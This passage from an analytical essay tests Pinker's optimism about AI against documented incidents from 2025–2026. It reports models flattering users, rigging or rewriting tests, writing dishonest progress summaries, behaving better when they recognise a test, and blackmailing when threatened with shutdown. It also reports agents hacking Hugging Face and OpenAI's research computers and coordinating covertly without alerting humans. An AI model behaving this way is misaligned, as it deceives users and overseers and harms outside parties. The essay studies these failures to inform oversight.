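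Companies sometimes delay corrections for reasons other than money. In 2019 Facebook dropped a plan to give emojis different weights because executives were reluctant to rank human emotions. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won. When Facebook finally stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile posts down didn't reduce liking or sharing. Some corrections that companies fear will be expensive may cost them almost nothing, but companies have to try them to find out.

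When a correction is expensive, Pinker's claim depends on someone outside the company forcing it, as governments did with factories and cars. Those governments could count the dead and injured, but the evidence about Facebook's formula was in internal memos that lawmakers saw only after Haugen had copied them.

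## Deployed chatbots and coding assistants

Some chatbot developers have published accounts of their own mistakes, including their pre-release test results, so outsiders don't have to rely on leaks as they did with Facebook. The fullest account concerns an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI tested the update in several ways and released it anyway, which makes this account the most direct check available on Pinker's claim that engineers test a system before putting it to use.

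### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company did this partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave). OpenAI was therefore designing for many goals at once, as Pinker says engineers do.

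The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user describes a foolish business plan. The main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If it makes up 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, even though the main signal still rates the frank reply higher. This is the kind of trade-off Russell described to Pinker.

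### What OpenAI's tests showed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it.

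Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

OpenAI launched an update with good metrics despite a few testers' misgivings, because users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

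A flattering model was likely to pass the A/B test because the test measured users' approval, which was also part of the reward. The only check that didn't depend on a score was having staff talk to the model, and OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the scores.

The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

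The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days. OpenAI wrote that this version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's fuller account of May 2 to a good postmortem of a technical outage.

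In that second account, OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an early trial for volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

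This case refutes the strong reading of Pinker's view. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so this was a gross error by OpenAI's own standards. The case fits the modest reading much better, because OpenAI noticed the error, withdrew the update within days and changed its procedures. OpenAI itself concluded that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use would help it find the rest.

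### Coding assistants that pass the tests

Commercial coding assistants also cheat on tests, as models did in the laboratory experiments. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and disclosed this fault in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests.

The model usually began by trying several general solutions, running the tests and looking for the errors. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote code that simply returned the values needed to pass the tests, or changed the tests to match its code. It often marked the special case with a comment, so a programmer who read the code could have noticed.

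Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Testing with users had missed it, because it was rare in normal use and appeared mostly after several failed attempts. Automated classifiers (programs that detect a particular kind of behaviour) found it in transcripts from training, and Anthropic partly fixed it before launch. It advised customers who still had trouble to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

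This is better evidence for Pinker's claim than the GPT-4o case, because the developer's own monitoring found the fault before release. But the monitoring worked only because it covered the right material. When Anthropic ran similar classifiers on the model's written reasoning for 9,833 varied prompts, the classifiers found no reward hacking.

In another of Anthropic's tests, multiple-choice questions came with code that revealed the expected answer. When the model switched to that answer, its written reasoning did not acknowledge using the code, so a reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have missed the cheating.

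### METR's report of June 2025

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found much more cheating in some settings. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, focused on o3, which OpenAI had released that April. On HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of attempts. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 30.4 percent of attempts, including every attempt at one task.

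METR suggested that the difference arose because models could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also interfered with how the software measured time.

METR then asked o3 whether its approach matched what the user had intended. It answered no ten times out of ten. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with results that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces:

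| Added instruction | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The small differences may be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a separate comparison of five models, in which o3 again cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

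These results are a serious problem for Pinker's claim about interpreting intentions, because the model could tell that its methods were not what the user wanted and used them anyway. The rates are less informative about everyday use, because most customers don't give a coding assistant a visible scoring program and ask for the highest score.

### Flattery and cheating in late 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was reporting large improvements in both faults. In June it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it also noted a new concern about what it called "wet blanket" responses. Discouraging users too much can be as unhelpful as flattering them, and a developer who measures only flattery might make the discouragement worse.

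Another Anthropic test that year asked models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to a digest of the results published by the company Digital Applied (2026), Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. This matters because many customers read the summary instead of the code.

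Outside evaluators still found plenty of cheating. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, collected several results:

- In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer.
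- METR found the same month that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same tasks. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's ability.
- In August the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions, looking for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained a severe case.

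The Transluce result is probably the most useful of the three for judging products, because it comes from real work. A programmer might not mind if an assistant finds an existing fix online, though this spoils a test of its skill. A false report that the work is finished is harder to excuse, but Transluce's figure doesn't show how many of those cases came from the training reward.

Good test results may also mean less as models get better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave several Claude models tasks with deliberate opportunities to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated least, about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But on one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line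 cut the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent (Fable 5.1).

peralice stressed that this was a few days' work and very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer could run a sensible test, get a reassuring answer and still release a model that cheats its customers. Engineers don't normally face this problem, since a bridge behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is standing on it.

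### When the reward is not to blame

A chatbot can misbehave in public for reasons that have little to do with a badly chosen reward. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length. Testing failed to catch this behavior, but nobody has shown that training rewarded it.

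Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X in July 2025. xAI blamed new instructions, active for about 16 hours, that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI removed the new instructions and apologised. They were badly chosen, but they were part of the product's set-up, not a score used in training.

OpenAI found a much clearer reward fault in 2026, after several versions of ChatGPT began frequently mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts that OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score replies higher when they mentioned such creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their output to train new models, which did the same. The harm was trivial, but the mechanism was the same as with flattery.

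A fault that disappears when the instructions change may still have come from training. OpenAI blamed training for GPT-4o's flattery, but a new system prompt reduced it before the company had replaced the model. Finding the cause requires comparing versions trained with different rewards, which usually only the developer can do.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

State prosecutors have a less innocent explanation for ChatGPT's flattery. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main allegation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage suicide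 and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing out releases without enough safety testing.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. The states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent investigations.

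*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company mentioned parental controls and break reminders, said no system could be perfect, and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, notes that all the incidents in the suits might date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

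These are allegations, and many concern harms that the training reward may not have caused. They matter here because the states and OpenAI disagree about whether the flattery was a mistake. OpenAI says the flattery in its April 2025 update was an accident caused by combining reward signals. If the states are right that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it, the training did what the company wanted, as Facebook's formula may have done.

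The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI did not want flattery as extreme as the April update's, but it doesn't show what the company wanted from the versions before and after. Seven private suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI originally released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If those warnings existed, the problem predated the thumbs-up signal, and restoring the previous version did not remove it.

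### Answers to the five questions

The two faults that developers explained most fully give quite different answers:

| Question | GPT-4o update | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone catch it before release? | Some testers had doubts, but OpenAI released it | Yes, though Anthropic repaired it only partly |
| Who caught it? | OpenAI, from early use and users' feedback | Anthropic's automated monitoring |
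| How long did correction take? | About five days from the start of the launch | Partial repairs came before launch |
| Did it return? | The update did not, but complaints about sycophancy continued | Later models also cheated on tests |
| What harm did it do? | Bad advice and encouragement, on an unknown scale | Faulty code and wasted work, on an unknown scale |

The evidence from Claude mostly supports Pinker's claim. The evidence from GPT-4o is mixed, because the company's tests missed the problem but it fixed it in five days, much faster than Facebook, which took years to change its weights. Five days was still long enough for a product with hundreds of millions of users to give a great deal of bad advice, some of it to people who were unwell.

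The o3 results fit the table less neatly because METR measured cheating on its own tasks rather than harm to customers. But they count against the idea that a developer will withhold a model until it stops cheating. OpenAI was selling o3 when METR published its report, and a model can be useful enough to sell even if it cheats on some tasks.

### What companies choose to publish

The comparison depends heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, how many testers had doubts, or any measure of how much the update increased sycophancy. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated "occasionally" and that its fixes had helped significantly, but it gave no rates. Other developers may have found similar faults without disclosing them, whether or not they fixed them.

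Published figures can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 appeared in May with incorrect results for a test that gave the models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic published the correct results in August, in a document about a later model, and corrected the original in September. The company deserves credit for recording the correction, but outsiders could not easily have found the error themselves.

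More detailed reports can still omit an important number. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model behave. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to trust the rest of the audit.

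Independent evaluators can fill some of these gaps if companies let them in. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Governments can demand records without a company's consent. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged and asked for details about sycophancy. Such records could show whether OpenAI's staff regarded flattery as a fault to remove or as a way to keep people talking.

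## Autonomous agents that broke rules in 2026

In 2018 Pinker said, correctly at the time, that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". On July 19, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to some of the company's own research computers. About a week earlier, agents taking the same test had broken into another company's servers.

Pinker made the remark while arguing that an intelligent machine won't necessarily have power as a goal. Whether these incidents count against him depends on the agents' goals as well as their actions.

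### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its models could be, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Starting on July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

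Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what followed. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

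On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave a message where other agents would see it. It asked for ideas, and others answered. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness.

OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those flags, because it had no second check on how they were obtained. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that such a check would reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, including tampering with the records of their own actions.

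This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents reasoned that its servers might hold records of earlier attempts at similar tests, and one found login details that users had left exposed online. On July 11 agents broke into the servers, and over the next day they gained control of more machines and obtained some private data. About 700 agents took part.

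Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running, and the investigators couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### What the agents were looking for

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" had tried to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They used an AI model to classify the reasons, allowing several per agent, in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment peaked.

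| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. Most of the agents were probably trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them.

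The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One said so in its reasoning and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Cheating spread in a similar way in Vaid's experiments. A few agents refused to take part. But when the investigators searched all the transcripts, they found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

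The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed in advance to only seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it. That model was one of the two that took part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

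*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who argued that groups such as METR can't be fully independent while their access depends on the company's goodwill. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* said that nobody should call the report independent at all. These objections weaken the finding about motive more than the basic account of events, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its own timeline.

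### OpenAI's own research computers

Starting on July 13, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network. By July 19, they had full administrator access to a cluster of research computers that ran the virtual machines in which OpenAI tests its models. A security alert that day led staff to the agents, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or customers' data.

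OpenAI later gave more detail in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026). It said five agents had built on the work of others to run commands on the research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This account comes only from OpenAI, because METR and Redwood did not investigate the episode.

Pinker's observation is out of date, since agents did take control of part of a lab. But they don't resemble the machine he was mocking, which wants to rule. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents valued power for its own sake, and taking over grading code is what one would expect from agents trying to pass a test.

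But this weakens the reassurance Pinker drew from the difference between intelligence and a desire for dominance. Control over computers helps with many goals, so even an agent with a narrow goal can seek control if the goal is hard to reach without it. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group.

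### A German wiki and a British test

OpenAI's agents had used an outside website, DseWiki, in a similar way that spring. It is a little-used German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. According to TechSpot, researchers catalogued 14,666 edits that agents made under 3,103 names between May 11 and July 2. The agents seem to have been working on timed research tasks, and they left one another answers and advice on cheating. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, agents made copies.

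A small group of outside researchers found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Other sources said legal advisers were among those who had resisted a wider investigation, but OpenAI denied this.

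OpenAI may have known much earlier. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Seetharaman and Satter say such visits came after the episode, so the order of events is unclear. OpenAI later called the wiki activity an example of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

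The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

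In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Pinsent Masons, it had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents understood that the people they were targeting were real.

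### Who noticed, and what changed

| Incident | Who noticed | Public disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 10–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, which made the connection on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | OpenAI paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI's research computers, July 13–19 | OpenAI's security monitoring, July 19 | OpenAI, at a conference on August 5 | The same measures |
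| DseWiki, May 11–July 2 | A moderator in June, outside researchers in late August, OpenAI at an unknown date | Reuters, September 4 | OpenAI promised a framework for reporting incidents |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July 25–28 | AISI's security team, July 28 | AISI, by late August | AISI restricted internet access and began adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable |

AISI responded fastest, stopping every run within an hour of the alert, although the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. OpenAI took much longer because it saw parts of the problem without understanding them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. Staff fixed the weakness they found and rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages, but the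 leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant those messages were. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

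OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of trying ever riskier ways to complete it. This training probably matters at least as much as the stricter security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The argument over "rogue"

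Many news reports called the agents rogue. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the description to OpenAI, but the phrase it quoted from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "a significant security incident". The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan and the technology writer Glyn Moody reject the word "rogue". So does Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which separates what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

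The sceptics have good evidence. OpenAI had trained some of the models to work in teams, and it told its agents to hack, removed safeguards and gave many of them impossible tasks. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower. Some LessWrong readers thought ExploitGym's impossible tasks were so clearly part of the cause that developers should stop using it.

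Even so, nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to one weakness in one program. The agents in the wiki case appear to have been doing ordinary research tasks, so hacking tests probably don't explain what they did. The agents were rogue in the sense that they acted outside what their operators authorised, but nobody has produced good evidence that they were hostile to people or pursuing a secret plan. In the transcripts, agents tampered with records to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed concerned with hiding from humans.

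The break-in is unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face made the break-in public before OpenAI admitted any part in it, and OpenAI then delayed some of its most important training.

The sceptical reading also supports Pinker less than it might seem to. If the agents did roughly what one should expect of capable systems in a badly designed test, the people who designed and ran the test are at fault, and Pinker's argument relies on such people being careful. California makes a similar accusation in a suit it filed on November 16. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These are allegations, but OpenAI itself wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

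### Was it specification gaming?

OpenAI classifies the break-in as reward hacking and illustrated its account with the boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race. The comparison is reasonable, and the finding about the agents' motive strengthens it, because they were studying the scorer.

Unlike the boat's method, which worked, the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. The agents were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer that existed only in their reasoning. Their attempt at specification gaming caused the damage even though it failed.

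This kind of test doesn't train the model either, so ExploitGym's flaws can't have taught the agents to cheat, and the tendency must have come from earlier. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. The model apparently kept cheating in a setting where it brought no reward.

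Score-seeking also doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of these believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the correct flag, so they had little to lose, but other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. If so, the agents had learned at least two habits, cheating and teamwork, which were much more dangerous together than either was alone.

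If the agents had only been trying to get answers, developers could reduce the risk by keeping answers off any computer an agent might reach. But agents trying to learn how a test works have a reason to attack anything connected with it, including the developer's own computers. The incident is further evidence against Pinker's claim about intentions, because these agents, like o3 in METR's earlier tests, knew they were going against their instructions, and most carried on.

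### Did the tests do their job?

All of these incidents happened during training or testing, so an optimist can argue that they show testing finding faults before release, as it should. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has withdrawn even from its own researchers. AISI says it exists to uncover such behaviour before developers deploy more capable systems.

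This defence works fairly well for AISI, whose own staff found the problem, stopped it, published an account and changed their methods. But the warning came from general security monitoring, because AISI had built nothing to watch the exercise as it ran, and an outsider who maintained a software project had to stop the worst of it.

The defence is much weaker for OpenAI. It was using ExploitGym to measure how well the model could hack, not to find out whether the model would hack somebody without permission. The test was supposed to stay contained, but staff at Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, had to detect the intrusion and end it.

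These cases also complicate Pinker's claim that engineers test a system before they give it power. To find out what an agent will do with powerful tools, engineers have to give it the tools or a very convincing imitation. OpenAI tried to contain its agents and failed, while AISI chose to give its agents access to the real internet. In both cases, the agents had the power to harm outsiders before testing was over.

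The incidents don't by themselves refute the strong reading of Pinker's view, which concerns systems that developers release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but it made up only about 5 percent of the agents in the attack and ran without its usual protections. The incidents fit the modest reading better, since people stopped the agents before any disaster and then made changes. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, the kind of early warning that Russell told Pinker to expect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, but added that people might not get another.

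Warnings are useful only if people hear about them. Hugging Face had its own reasons to report a break-in, but the public learned about the wiki only because outsiders went looking. The European Commission told reporters that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. Nolan found that no U.S. law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

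## Whether fixes last

OpenAI and AISI changed their procedures after the incidents of 2026, and OpenAI began training its models to report broken tasks. The modest reading of Pinker's claim holds only if fixes like these work and continue to work in the next model.

Suppose the company finds that its email program is closing enquiries unanswered, and adds a penalty for every closure without a reply. If the program then starts solving customers' problems, the company has removed the fault. If it sends everyone the same useless reply, the company has only displaced the fault, because the program now games its score in another way. The program might also learn to write replies that look like solutions to the staff who check them. The company has then concealed the fault, because the program still fails customers but no longer shows the signs that staff look for.

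Unanswered closures fall to zero in all three cases, so repeating the test that prompted the repair won't show which case has occurred. The company needs a different test, one that the repair didn't train the program to pass.

### Rates from one model to the next

Developers report much lower rates of several faults in their newer models:

| Fault and test | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
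| Flattering replies in OpenAI's targeted tests | GPT-4o: 14.5% | GPT-5: under 6% |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's fictional company | Claude Opus 4: up to 96% | Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to May 2026: 0% |
| Dishonest summaries of failed coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 3.7%; Claude Mythos 5: 6.0% |
| Severely harmful actions in a simulated hacking exercise | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

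OpenAI published the figures on flattery when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The blackmail results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The results on summaries come from Digital Applied, which also reports that Mythos 5 tended to present a real bug as a "design decision".

The hacking exercise imitates a real incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed the code. Anthropic later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran newer models in it. The newer models caused harm only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

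The four comparisons can't be combined into one trend, because each uses a different test and none covers the whole period from early 2025 to late 2026. Outside the table, *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, a lower rate than any earlier Claude model's. The rate fell to 20 percent when the instructions discouraged cheating, which is still high. This drop is probably progress, since instructions had almost no effect on o3 in METR's tests, although the tasks were different.

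OpenAI has made progress on flattery but has not clearly made similar progress on cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the worst cheating record of any public model in METR's June 2026 comparison. For Google, Dragan and Popa (2026) wrote in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but that description can't be compared with an earlier model's rate.

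A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Fable 5 did well on honest summaries, but Wirebyte reports that it had the most confirmed cheats, 38, in a benchmark of 200 security repairs. This is thin evidence, since the count depends heavily on how the benchmark defines a cheat.

A lower rate of cheating doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, but also said that people used it more autonomously than earlier models and that it was better at getting round restrictions. If a model cheats half as often per task but does three times as many tasks, it cheats 50% more in total, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats.

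### How Anthropic stopped the blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix in unusual detail, including an attempt that worked badly. In the blackmail test, an AI agent at a fictional company reads emails revealing that it will soon be wiped and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had not learned to do this from any reward. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training had been conversations without tool use. When the model acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The fault was therefore a gap in training rather than specification gaming, but the attempt to fix it is still a good test of whether corrections carry over to new situations.

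The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI passed up a chance to misbehave, in scenarios written to resemble the tests. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

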